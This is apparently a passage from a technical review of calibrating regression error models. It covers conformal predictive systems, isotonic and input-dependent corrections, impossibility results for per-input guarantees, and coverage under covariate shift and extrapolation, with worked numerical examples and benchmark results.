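The corrections described so far give a single probability with no guarantee for finite samples. A conformal predictive system, which Vladimir Vovk and coauthors introduced in 2017, instead gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability. Its guarantee requires only that the held-out and new cases are exchangeable.

Suppose D exceeds ε in 12 of 99 held-out cases. Adding the new case makes 100, of which N exceed ε, where N is 12 or 13. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100. Someone who knew all 100 discrepancies, but not which belonged to the new case, would correctly give it a probability of N/100. We don't know N, but N/100 must be either 12 or 13 percent. With K exceedances among m held-out cases, the bounds are

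K/(m + 1) and (K + 1)/(m + 1)

This argument doesn't depend on the input x, so the bounds are 12 and 13 percent at every input. Repeating the count for every tolerance gives two distribution functions that are 1/(m + 1) apart, a gap called the system's thickness.

N/100 is guaranteed to be calibrated over repeated draws of both the held-out cases and the new one. In any single draw, the held-out cases may contain unusually few exceedances, and then both bounds will be too low. The bounds are therefore not a confidence interval for the overall rate. Twelve exceedances in 99 cases are compatible with an overall rate of anywhere from about 6 to 20 percent.

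The developer can make the answer depend on x by scaling the errors as in the scaled-residual estimator, with σ̂(x) estimated from other data. K is then the number of held-out cases whose scaled error exceeds ε/σ̂(x).

Suppose 5 of the 99 scaled errors exceed 2 and 31 exceed 1. At ε = 2, the lower and upper bounds are 5 and 6 percent where σ̂(x) = 1, and 31 and 32 percent where σ̂(x) = 2.

The scaled errors are still exchangeable, so the band still contains a PIT-calibrated distribution. But the guarantee no longer covers even the average exceedance rate at a fixed tolerance. Suppose A and C are equally common and σ̂ is the wrong way round, with 2 at A and 1 at C. With plenty of data, the method then gives A a 33.1 percent chance of exceeding ε = 2 and C a 15.9 percent chance. These average 24.5 percent, while the true average is 18.1 percent, which the unscaled version would have matched.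 So scaling lets the probabilities vary with x but loses the guarantee on their average, and whether they vary correctly depends on σ̂.

A developer can also start from signed residuals, adding each held-out residual to the new prediction to form a distribution of Y. In *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems*, Allen and colleagues prove that when the residuals come from a separate split, this gives the same system as the conformal method applied to signed residuals. The equivalence also holds if both methods divide the residuals by σ̂(x), but not if the regression is refitted with the new case included. But for an absolute tolerance, D is slightly better, because reading the two tails of a residual distribution separately counts the uncertainty about the new case twice. The bounds in the example would then be 12 and 14 percent.

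### Binning and isotonic versions

The argument about N/100 extends beyond simple counting to any procedure whose forecasts are calibrated on the data used to fit it, as Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*. If we could fit the procedure to the held-out cases plus the new one, its forecast for the new case would be calibrated too, since the new case is equally likely to be any of them. We don't know the new outcome, so we fit the procedure once for each possible outcome and report the range of forecasts, which must contain the calibrated one. For the exceedance probability at one tolerance, two fits are enough, one in which the new case's error exceeds ε and one in which it doesn't.

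The guarantee for a new case has the same type of calibration that the procedure has on its own data, so a procedure with a stronger type gives a stronger guarantee. Binning has the strongest type, distribution calibration. The developer sorts cases into bins by a rule learned from other data and counts the exceedances in the new case's bin. If 10 of the 49 held-out cases in that bin are exceedances, the bounds are 10/50 and 11/50, or 20 and 22 percent. The band contains a distribution-calibrated forecast, which is also exceedance-calibrated at every tolerance. Allen and colleagues prove that every procedure with distribution calibration on its own data is a form of binning.

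Binning by stated probability would correct the probabilities in the example with the reversed σ̂. The cases given 33.1 percent are all A, and those given 15.9 percent are all C, so with enough data the bins would give 4.6 and 31.7 percent. But a single bin containing every case has the same guarantee, even though it gives the same bounds at every input.

The isotonic version needs a risk score but no bins. Suppose six held-out cases, in order of increasing risk, have exceedance indicators 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the new case falls between the third and fourth. If the new case doesn't exceed ε, the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, **0**, 0, 1, 1, with the new case in bold. Isotonic regression averages the three middle values, which gives the new case a probability of 1/3. If it does exceed ε, the middle values are 1, **1**, 0, and the probability is 2/3. For yes-or-no outcomes, this pair of probabilities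 is called a Venn-Abers prediction. Applying the same procedure at every tolerance gives a band for the whole distribution. The band contains a forecast that is exceedance-calibrated at every tolerance, even if the real risk doesn't rise with the score.

The range from 33 to 67 percent is wide because few cases are nearby. Allen and colleagues treat the width of this range, its thickness, as a measure of how uncertain the probability itself is. Their upper bound on the average thickness, 14n^(−1/6), has little practical use because it falls below 1 only when n exceeds 7.5 million. Bands can be much thinner on real data. In forecasts of how long patients would stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, the thickness was usually close to zero, and it reached 1 in only 54 of 77,312 test cases.

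For the same patients, a standard conformal system based on least squares covered the intended share overall, but it covered too many patients with short predicted stays and too few with long ones. The binned and isotonic versions, which have stronger guarantees, had roughly the right coverage across all predicted stays. So did conformalized quantile regression, which lacks those guarantees but adapts to the input. All the predictive systems performed about equally well on temperatures at 35 European weather stations, because the spread of outcomes hardly changed with the forecast.

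### Corrections that depend on the input

None of these corrections can separate two inputs that have the same score or fall in the same bin. To do that, the correction has to use x. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, developed such a method, first called Cal-PIT and later LADaR. It replaces the single curve H with a separate curve for every input:

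G(u | x) = P(Z ≤ u | X = x)

If the stated distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, the true exceedance probability is exactly

p(x) = 1 − G(F̂(ε | x) | x)

Suppose the error model predicts no bias and a noise of 1 at all three inputs, so that F̂(2 | x) is 0.954 everywhere. The true values of G(0.954 | x) are 0.954 at A, 0.691 at B and 0.683 at C, so the correct probabilities of exceeding the tolerance are 4.6, 30.9 and 31.7 percent. A single curve would use the average, 0.776, and give 22.4 percent for all three.

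To learn G, LADaR draws several random levels u for each held-out case and labels each level by whether Z ≤ u. A model, often a neural network, then predicts the label from x and u, constrained so that its output never falls as u rises. The resulting error in p(x) equals the error in G at that point, so the method doesn't avoid the difficulty of estimating p(x). The method helps when the original model is nearly right, because G is then close to the same straight line at every input and easier to learn.

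The original distribution must also allow for every error that can occur. If it gives zero probability to errors above ε, then F̂(ε | x) = 1. Because G(1 | x) = 1 regardless of the data, reshaping the distribution leaves that probability at zero. A quantile model has this problem when its highest estimated percentile is below ε.

In a simulation with two input variables, Dey and colleagues measured how often 90 percent prediction sets from LADaR and several conformal methods contained the true value at each point of a grid. Only LADaR consistently had the right coverage across the grid, and it needed at least 2,000 cases, half for the original model and half for the correction. Another demonstration, with one input variable, used 10,000 correction cases.

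Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, reduce the data needed by assuming a formula for the curve at each input:

G(u | x) = 1 − (1 − u^a)^b

A flexible model, such as boosted trees or a neural network, learns how a and b depend on x. When both equal 1, the correction leaves the probability unchanged. Every held-out case helps estimate a and b, including those with small errors, so the method doesn't rely on counting rare exceedances near x.

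As with any assumed shape, more data won't remove the remaining errors if the true curve doesn't follow the formula. Suppose the original model gives C a noise of 1, and a is fixed at 1. Choosing b = 0.37 corrects the probability at ε = 2 from 4.6 to 31.7 percent. The same b gives 65.3 percent at ε = 1, where the true value is 61.7, and 2.8 percent at ε = 4, where the true value is 4.6. Adjusting a as well may reduce these errors.

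In simulations with 25 to 100 correction cases, the formula gave more accurate distributions than the flexible version of LADaR. Its advantage was largest with the fewest cases and in the upper tail. Cucuzzella and colleagues then applied both to the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of storm intensity. They learned the corrections from 2,395 observation sequences from 171 storms and tested them on 95 later storms. The flexible version increased the root mean square error from 12.11 to 12.96 knots, while the formula reduced it slightly, to 12.05.

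The formula improved the CRPS by 1 percent overall, but by 18 percent when the score counted only the range above the 95th percentile of the errors. This supports using it for rare, large errors, although sequences from the same storm are related, so the effective sample is much smaller than 2,395. Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that a correction can make forecasts worse if its inputs omit important information that the original model used.

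### Correcting groups

A less ambitious goal is multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right on average at each level of stated probability within each of a chosen set of groups.

A simple procedure starts with any error model and a list of groups:

1. Divide the stated probabilities into a few levels.
2. Find a group and a level where the average stated probability differs from the observed exceedance rate by more than an agreed amount.
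3. Shift the probabilities of those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

The groups can overlap, so correcting one may throw off the probabilities in another, but the process still ends. Shifting the probabilities for a share w of all cases by a gap g lowers the average Brier loss on the correction data by wg², and the loss can't fall below zero. If the agreed minimum gap is 5 percentage points and every corrected set contains at least 2 percent of cases, each correction lowers the loss by at least 0.00005.

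This procedure can correct the model that gives both A and C 18.1 percent, even though no map of the stated probability can improve it. If A and C are on the list of groups, shifting each group's probability by 13.6 points corrects both. Each shift lowers the Brier loss by 0.5 × 0.136², or 0.009, and together they remove the model's entire grouping loss of 0.018. If no group on the list separates A from C, the procedure leaves the model unchanged.

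Correcting probabilities for many groups takes a lot of data. A group containing a tenth of 1,000 correction cases has 100, and dividing these evenly among five probability levels leaves 20 at each level. If the true rate is 20 percent, the observed rate at that level has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes 400 cases at each level of each group.

Searching many groups also turns up gaps due to chance. Twenty groups with five levels each make 100 comparisons, and even if every probability were right, about five would show a gap of more than 18 points. Correcting those gaps would make the probabilities worse. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a short list of groups in advance, ignoring gaps that are small compared with their standard errors, and checking on fresh cases that each correction lowers the Brier loss.

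## What can be guaranteed at a single input?

Correcting a group's probabilities makes them right on average for its members, but the user of a prediction wants to know about one case. To show how uncertain an estimate of 20 percent is, an error model could output an interval with it, such as 15 to 25 percent. Ideally, 90 percent of such intervals would contain the true p(x), whatever the distribution of the data. For p(x), this "distribution-free" guarantee usually requires intervals too wide to be useful.

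### Why the interval must also contain the outcome

The limit comes from Barber's theorem on yes-or-no labels, which applies here with the label recording whether the error exceeds the tolerance. The theorem assumes only that the intervals contain p(x) at least 90 percent of the time on average over held-out datasets and new inputs, a weaker requirement than 90 percent at every input. Even so, if no input value ever repeats, as with continuous measurements, the intervals must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90 percent of the time.

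The proof uses the same idea as the example of two places with identical rain records. Suppose p(x) is 30 percent at every input. In a "preset" setting, p(x) is instead 1 at a random 30 percent of inputs and 0 at the rest, so every outcome is fixed in advance. If no input repeats, the held-out indicators look the same in both settings, and so do any intervals calculated from them. In the preset setting p(x) equals the outcome, so intervals that must contain p(x) 90 percent of the time must contain the outcome that often. They must therefore do the same in the original setting, where p(x) is 30 percent.

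Recording the full size of each error doesn't help, because the preset setting can fix the discrepancy at each input in the same way.

### How wide the interval must be

When p(x) is 10 percent, an interval containing only 0 covers the outcome 90 percent of the time. Barber bounds interval length by also allowing preset probabilities between 0 and 1. The data still look the same as long as the preset values average to the true p(x).

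Suppose p(x) is 0.5 everywhere. The preset values can be spread evenly between 0 and 1, since their average is then 0.5. An interval that contains such a random value 90 percent of the time must have an average length of at least 0.9.

If p(x) is 10 percent everywhere, the preset value can be 0 at 80 percent of inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the other 20 percent. An interval that always contains 0 is right at those 80 percent of inputs. To be right 90 percent of the time overall, it must also contain the preset value at half of the remaining inputs, so its average length must be at least 0.5.

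| p(x), the same at every input | Minimum average length, 90% confidence | Minimum average length, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

These lengths don't depend on the number of held-out cases. With a million cases and a p(x) of 50 percent, counting exceedances gives the overall rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the interval for p(x) at a new input must still have an average length of 90 percentage points. The minimum average length is smaller when exceedances are rare, though at 90 percent confidence and a p(x) of up to 10 percent it is still five times p(x). There is no minimum if x completely determines whether the prediction misses, because p(x) is then always 0 or 1.

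Barber also gives a method whose intervals approach the minimum length when p(x) can be estimated accurately. With plenty of data, if p(x) is 50 percent at every input, the method returns the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. If p(x) is 10 percent at every input, it returns an interval from 0 to a random number between 0 and 1. These intervals satisfy the guarantee but don't help anyone decide whether to trust a prediction.

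None of this means that estimates of p(x) are inaccurate, only that the data can't prove them accurate.

### When inputs repeat

Some inputs repeat, such as answers to a short questionnaire. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies inputs that take M equally likely values, as well as less even distributions. With n held-out cases, intervals can become narrow only if M is small compared with n². The shortest possible average length is then roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data.

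The n² comes from counting pairs. A thousand cases form about 500,000 pairs, and each pair has a 1/M chance of sharing an input, where M is the number of possible input values. If M is 10,000, we expect about 50 matching pairs. If M is 100 million, we almost certainly get none.

A matching pair is valuable because it can separate a wrong probability from noise. If the model states q at an input where the true probability is p, two independent cases at that input have indicators I₁ and I₂ that satisfy

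E[(I₁ − q)(I₂ − q)] = (p − q)²

A single case gives only the Brier loss, which mixes (p − q)² with noise. For the model that assigns 18.1 percent to both A and C, the average product over matching pairs would be 0.018, which is exactly its grouping loss. Distinguishing that from zero would take a few hundred pairs.

Lee and Barber's method starts with any estimate of p(x), uses repeated inputs to measure its average squared error, and puts the same margin around the estimate at every input. It works even when M is larger than n and the new input has probably never appeared. The guarantee still holds only on average over inputs, and the intervals are narrow only if the original estimate is good.

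Repeats quickly become rare as each input includes more measurements. Ten measurements, each rounded to ten levels, have 10 billion possible combinations. If all were equally likely, n² would reach that number only at 100,000 cases. Many combinations may be very unlikely in practice, so fewer cases may be needed. Coarser rounding also produces more repeats, but the interval then describes the average risk across all inputs that round to the same values.

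### Prediction intervals that are right at every input

An older impossibility result concerns intervals for y rather than for p(x). No useful method can guarantee 90 percent coverage at every input, rather than only on average, for every distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a version of this result, building on a lemma from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012). At almost every input whose exact value has probability zero, a method with that guarantee must return a set of infinite length at least 90 percent of the time.

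*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof in which the distribution of y changes at only one input. The held-out data will almost certainly not include that input, so the method's output there stays the same. But y could now lie anywhere in a very wide range, and the output must still contain y 90 percent of the time, so on average the output must include 90 percent of the range. Since the range can be as wide as we like, the average length has no limit. When y has a known finite range, no such method gives a shorter average length than returning the whole range 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise.

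Vovk's version for categories applies to whether the error exceeds the tolerance. At almost every non-repeating input, a method with this guarantee can leave "exceeds the tolerance" out of its set of possible outcomes at most 10 percent of the time, even if the regressor is never wrong there.

Some assumptions about the distribution make it possible to guarantee coverage at a single input. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that in linear regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, the standard prediction interval has the right coverage at every input.

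### Can individual calibration be checked?

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that no test on a finite dataset can verify individual calibration for a deterministic forecaster, one that always outputs the same distribution for the same input.

Suppose a test approves a correct error model 95 percent of the time. If the outcome at each input is instead fixed in advance by one draw from its true distribution, the model's stated distributions become badly wrong at every input. Yet for at least one set of draws, the test still approves the model at least 95 percent of the time. The same construction rules out verifying calibration in every possible group of a given size, if that size is less than half of the inputs. Data can still show that a model is wrong, for example when misses in some group are much more common than stated.

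Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem with randomized forecasts. The forecaster draws a number R uniformly between 0 and 1, then states a distribution that depends on both x and R. Individual calibration now requires the PIT values at each input to be uniformly distributed over repeated draws of both R and y. The forecaster meets this requirement if y always falls at percentile R of the stated distribution, and one outcome per input is enough to check how closely y matches that percentile.

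However, a forecaster can satisfy this condition without using x. Zhao and colleagues construct one whose distributions are so wide that every realistic outcome falls near percentile R. Applied to the discrepancy D, it would give an exceedance probability of about 1 − R. At input A with ε = 2, that might be 80 percent one time and 15 percent the next, although the true probability is always 4.6 percent.

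To discourage this, they also train the forecaster to concentrate its distributions around the observed outcomes. On community crime-rate data, putting more weight on calibration almost always improved calibration in the worst groups but made the distributions less informative. They say the approach is most useful when x almost determines y, because it loses much more precision when outcomes are noisy.

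The randomized version does offer some protection over many decisions. Suppose a user accepts predictions only when the stated exceedance probability is at most 25 percent. If the forecaster for D is individually calibrated in the randomized sense, then at every input the chance that a prediction is both accepted and wrong by more than ε is at most 25 percent. Zhao and colleagues apply a similar rule to a bank whose customers exploit errors in its credit forecasts. In simulations, the randomized forecasts earned the bank more than standard ones when customers applied strategically, but less when they applied at random.

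This guarantee is of little use to someone facing a single case. The forecaster that ignores x also satisfies it, by accepting a random quarter of predictions. At an input where the regressor always misses, every prediction that forecaster accepts is a miss, although the stated risk is at most 25 percent. Averaging several random forecasts does not give the user a more reliable probability, because the average no longer has the calibration property.

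### What smoothness assumptions buy

In the preset settings, p(x) can jump between inputs that are almost identical. If we assume that it changes gradually, nearby cases become informative. Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, assume that the percentiles of a fixed regressor's residuals change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. They estimate the percentiles at x from held-out cases within a chosen distance. With some further conditions on the error distribution, the estimates converge at the best possible rate. Without a smoothness assumption, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

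Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' result, partly because the proof of that result fixes each outcome exactly, while real outcomes may be continuous. But Zhao and colleagues note that their proof also works with a little noise around each fixed outcome. The smoothness assumption is the more important difference, because it excludes distributions that jump from input to input.

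To see where the rate comes from, suppose we estimate p(x) by counting exceedances among the cases within distance h. Let β measure smoothness: β = 1 means that p(x) changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and β = 2 means that its slope does too. The bias from using neighbors is then roughly proportional to h^β. With n cases in d dimensions, the number of neighbors is proportional to nh^d, so the random error is proportional to 1/√(nh^d). Choosing h to balance the two gives an error proportional to

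n^(−β/(2β + d))

For β = 1 and ten input dimensions, this is n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 (2¹²) times as much data. It takes 8 times as much in one dimension with β = 1, and 128 times as much in ten dimensions with β = 2. Barber adds that d can sometimes be replaced by a smaller number if the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface. For a three-dimensional surface and β = 1, halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

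A good regressor can also help, because subtracting its predictions from the outcomes can make the percentiles vary much less with x, which reduces L. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend modeling the residuals instead of the original outcomes. In their bound, L and n appear together as L^d/n, so in ten dimensions halving L has the same effect as having 1,024 times as much data.

These rates give intervals for p(x) only if the user knows how smooth p(x) is. Barber explains that an interval at a given input that must allow for a rougher function cannot be as narrow as one that assumes a smoother function, even when the true function is smoother. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) traces the difficulty to measuring the estimate's bias. For example, if 20 of 100 nearby cases exceed the tolerance, a rough 95 percent interval for the neighbors'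 average risk is 12 to 28 percent. The interval for p(x) is 7 to 33 percent if the user assumes that p(x) is within 5 percentage points of that average, an assumption that has to come from knowledge of the application.

### Guarantees for averages and groups

An average exceedance rate is easier to guarantee than the rate at a single input, because it can be estimated by counting how often errors exceed the tolerance, but it can hide differences between groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) ask whether a method could guarantee 95 percent coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of all cases, without knowing the groups in advance.

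A simple way to guarantee 95 percent coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of the inputs is to aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5/10, or 5 percent. There is a proof that no method can achieve this guarantee with essentially shorter intervals on average. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes guarantees for every large group as a trivial consequence of overall ones. By the same arithmetic, if errors exceed the tolerance for 2 percent of all inputs, they exceed it for at most 20 percent of the inputs in any group containing a tenth of the total.

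Much stronger guarantees are possible when the developer chooses the groups in advance. Vovk shows that applying conformal prediction separately within each category guarantees coverage in each one. This prevents a nominal 5 percent error rate from being, say, 10 percent for men and 0 percent for women. For exceedance rates, the developer can count the exceedances in each group and calculate an exact binomial interval. With 20 exceedances among 200 independent cases, the 95 percent interval for the group's rate is 6.2 to 15.0 percent, with no assumption about smoothness or the shape of the errors. Making 20 such intervals hold simultaneously would widen each by roughly half.

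A group of inputs can also be defined by weights instead of a sharp boundary. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, describe bins, neighborhoods and kernel-weighted averages as different ways of weighting the miss rate across inputs. Their method bounds a combined measure of the local miss rates, mainly their root mean square, rather than each rate separately. If the root mean square is at most 10 percent, local miss rates can exceed 20 percent at most a quarter of the time, whereas an ordinary average of 10 percent would allow this up to half of the time. The guarantee holds exactly in finite samples and needs no assumption about the distribution. In tests on simulated data and abalone measurements, the method controlled local miss rates well. Where standard conformal prediction also did, the two methods produced prediction sets of similar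 size.

The user still has to choose a group, which is the reference class problem from the life-insurance example. A narrower group may be more relevant, but if it has only ten held-out cases and two misses, the 95 percent interval for its miss rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

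## What happens when new inputs differ from the held-out data?

Estimates of p(x) come from held-out errors, and the guarantees on average rates assume new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. That assumption often fails when a regressor stays in use for months. How much this matters depends on how the new cases differ.

In a covariate shift, inputs arrive in new proportions, but the distribution of errors at each input stays the same. Suppose half of the held-out cases are like input A and half are like C, so that 18.1 percent miss by more than ε = 2. If the share of C rises to 90 percent, the miss rate becomes

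0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 31.7 = 29.0 percent

After the shift, an error model that gives 4.6 percent at A and 31.7 percent at C is still right at both. A model that gives 18.1 percent everywhere was exceedance-calibrated before the shift but is now 11 points too low on average.

In extrapolation, new inputs fall where there are no held-out cases. An exceedance probability still exists there, but the held-out data contain no direct evidence about it. In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, if wear in a machine raises the true values at A by 1.5, the regressor becomes biased there. This raises p from 4.6 to 30.9 percent, even though the inputs look the same.

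| Change | Old estimate of p(x) | Exceedance calibration | Guaranteed average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Still right if it was right before | Sure to survive only if p(x) was right at every input | Lost, but weighting can restore it |
| Extrapolation | No evidence at the new inputs | Unknown | Lost, and weighting can't restore it |
| Concept shift | Out of date | Usually lost | Lost, and weighting can't restore it |

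The kind of change a user faces depends partly on which variables x includes. If x doesn't distinguish A from C, a rise in the share of C is a concept shift for the error model, because the error at the same x is now more likely to exceed the tolerance. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) give a real example in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. Their air-quality data vary with the date, which is not an input, so seasonal effects can alter the relation between sensor readings and pollution.

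### Weighting the held-out cases

Under covariate shift, the held-out errors are still the right kind of evidence, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each held-out case the weight

w(x) = (density of x among new cases) / (density of x among held-out cases)

and estimating the new miss rate as Σ w(xᵢ)Iᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), where Iᵢ is the exceedance indicator. In the example, cases like A get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and cases like C get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is then (0.2 × 4.6 + 1.8 × 31.7)/2, or 29.0 percent, without a single new label.

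The price is a smaller effective sample, which a common rule of thumb puts at

(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

With 500 held-out cases like A and 500 like C, the effective sample size is about 610 when 90 percent of new inputs are like C. If only 10 of the 1,000 held-out cases were like C, it would be about 12, because those 10 cases would carry 90 percent of the weight.

Analysts rarely know the two densities, but they can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from held-out ones. If the classifier gives x a probability c of being new, the odds c/(1 − c) are proportional to w(x), which is enough because constant factors cancel. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, resampled to make some inputs more common. Ordinary 90 percent conformal intervals covered only 82.2 percent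 of the shifted cases. Weighted intervals covered 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated weights. Their coverage varied more from trial to trial than coverage without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

The same weights turn a conformal predictive system into a weighted one. The new case now enters the count with its own weight, so the bounds on the exceedance probability become

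Σ w(xᵢ)Iᵢ / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) and (Σ w(xᵢ)Iᵢ + w(x)) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x))

If the held-out data contain 50 cases like A with 2 misses and 50 like C with 16, the weighted bounds for a new case like C are 28.7 and 30.5 percent, compared with 17.8 and 18.8 percent without weights. The weighted bounds still pool both kinds of case, so a new case like A also gets about 29 percent. If the new input were of a kind that is 900 times as common now as in the held-out data, its own weight would far exceed the total weight of the held-out cases, and the bounds would be 3 and 93 percent. Bounds that wide are uninformative, but they accurately reflect how little can be learned about such an input from the held-out cases.

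Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) proposed these systems in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* and conjectured, with support from simulations, that they were calibrated. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) proved in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* that the band contains a calibrated distribution when the weights are known, and extended the result to the binning and isotonic versions.

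When the weights are estimated, the method puts a lower and an upper limit on each weight and outputs the widest band that any weights within those limits could produce. If the limits contain all the true weights 95 percent of the time, the band contains a calibrated distribution at least that often. The band can be wide. If every weight in the example could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the bounds for the new case like C would widen from 28.7 and 30.5 percent to about 15 and 50 percent.

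The weighted guarantee, like the unweighted one, holds on average over possible held-out samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that aiming for a stricter coverage level gives prediction sets that, with high probability, reach the desired coverage for the held-out sample actually drawn.

### Why an error model extrapolates blindly

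Suppose the held-out inputs run from 0 to 10, and the regressor is unbiased throughout that range, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Beyond 10 the true curve bends away from the regressor's predictions, and by x = 13 the bias is 1.5. For a tolerance of 2, the exceedance probability is 4.6 percent everywhere in the held-out range but 30.9 percent at x = 13. An error model trained on the held-out residuals will probably still return something close to 4.6 percent at 13. Like the regressor, it was trained only on inputs from 0 to 10, and the data there would be the same if the curve didn't bend.

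How error estimates fail on such inputs depends on the type of model. In one test, Lawal and colleagues trained models on buildings whose windows covered at most 25 percent of the floor area, then predicted the heating load of buildings at 40 percent. Averaged over buildings, two tree-based methods predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square meter, the value they had learned at 25 percent, when the observed average was 25.4. A tree returns the same value for every input beyond its last split, so neither the predictions nor the intervals changed beyond the training range. The 95 percent intervals from tree-based methods contained the observed load for between 2 and 4 percent of these buildings. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this because it widened the intervals by an amount learned where the predictions were good.

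Distance from the training data is one of three signals available without labels from the new region. It shows that an input is unfamiliar, but a regressor may still extrapolate well to unfamiliar inputs. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) widens predictions continuously with distance, and on a wine dataset coverage stayed roughly constant as distance grew. However, the right rate of widening varies between problems, and confirming it requires labels at those distances.

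Disagreement among an ensemble's members adds information about the regressor itself, but only where the members extrapolate differently. If they all continue the same wrong trend, they agree. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were much too narrow and covered only 60 percent of cases.

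The variance of a Gaussian process grows away from the data by an amount that the chosen kernel fixes in advance. For example, if a Gaussian process models the regressor's bias and the noise variance is 1, the probability of exceeding ε = 2 far from any held-out case is 15.7 percent when the prior variance of the bias is 1 and 37.1 percent when it is 4. Both probabilities come only from the assumptions. On ship-propulsion data, Lawal and colleagues found that one kernel gave intervals that covered every case but were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel by validation on the old data reduced coverage to 80 percent on the ship-propulsion data and raised it from 8 to 48 percent on the heating data.

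### PAGER

Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *PAGER*, made an early attempt to fix these weaknesses. They first showed that uncertainty alone misses failures, using a curve that follows x² except on one stretch, where it drops by 20. Part of that stretch had no training data, and there the network's uncertainty was low although its predictions were far off.

PAGER therefore adds a check against known labels. It trains the network to predict the outcome at a new input x from a random training case r (the "anchor") and the difference x − r. The spread of the predictions for x across different anchors serves as the uncertainty. The network then uses x as the anchor to predict the outcomes of training cases, whose true values are known, and the largest error is a second score. PAGER divides each score into a lowest quarter, a middle half and a highest quarter, and combines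 the two groupings into four levels of risk.

The comparison included DEUP, which trains a separate error predictor. It used nine tabular datasets, each with two ways of hiding part of the outcome range during training. The main measure was the share of cases placed in the two lower risk levels whose errors were actually in the worst fifth. This share was lower for the simpler version of PAGER than for DEUP in 17 of the 18 comparisons. On one aircraft-control dataset, for example, it was 0.9 percent for PAGER and 14.4 percent for DEUP.

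Extra calibration data closed much of the gap between DEUP and PAGER. When the task was to predict how far an image had been rotated, DEUP's share fell from 14.9 to 4.6 percent, and PAGER's from 3.3 to 2.6 percent. This fits the argument about blind extrapolation, since an error predictor improves greatly once it has relevant errors to learn from. PAGER's levels depend on quantiles of the batch being scored, so some cases can land in the top level even when every prediction is within tolerance, and none of the levels corresponds to a probability of exceeding ε.

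### Failures measured under shift

The 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues tests the more common signals, but not PAGER, on shifts that engineers encounter. Five of its seven datasets require extrapolation, for example to older concrete, hotter days or faster ships. The other two involve concept shifts, one from a new type of fault in jet engines and the other from a pollution sensor entering its first winter. Each test also has a milder version that keeps some overlap between old and new cases. The table gives the average coverage of intervals meant to cover 95 percent.

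| Method | Same distribution | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width under severe shift (share of outcome range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, scaled by Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

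Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, average coverage was 46 percent under extrapolation and 81 percent under concept shift. The chance of falling outside the interval, stated as 5 percent, was therefore 54 percent under extrapolation and 19 percent under concept shift. Settings that improved the intervals on the old data also tended to improve them under mild shift, but under severe shift the correlation was 0.04, so validation on the old data gave little protection there.

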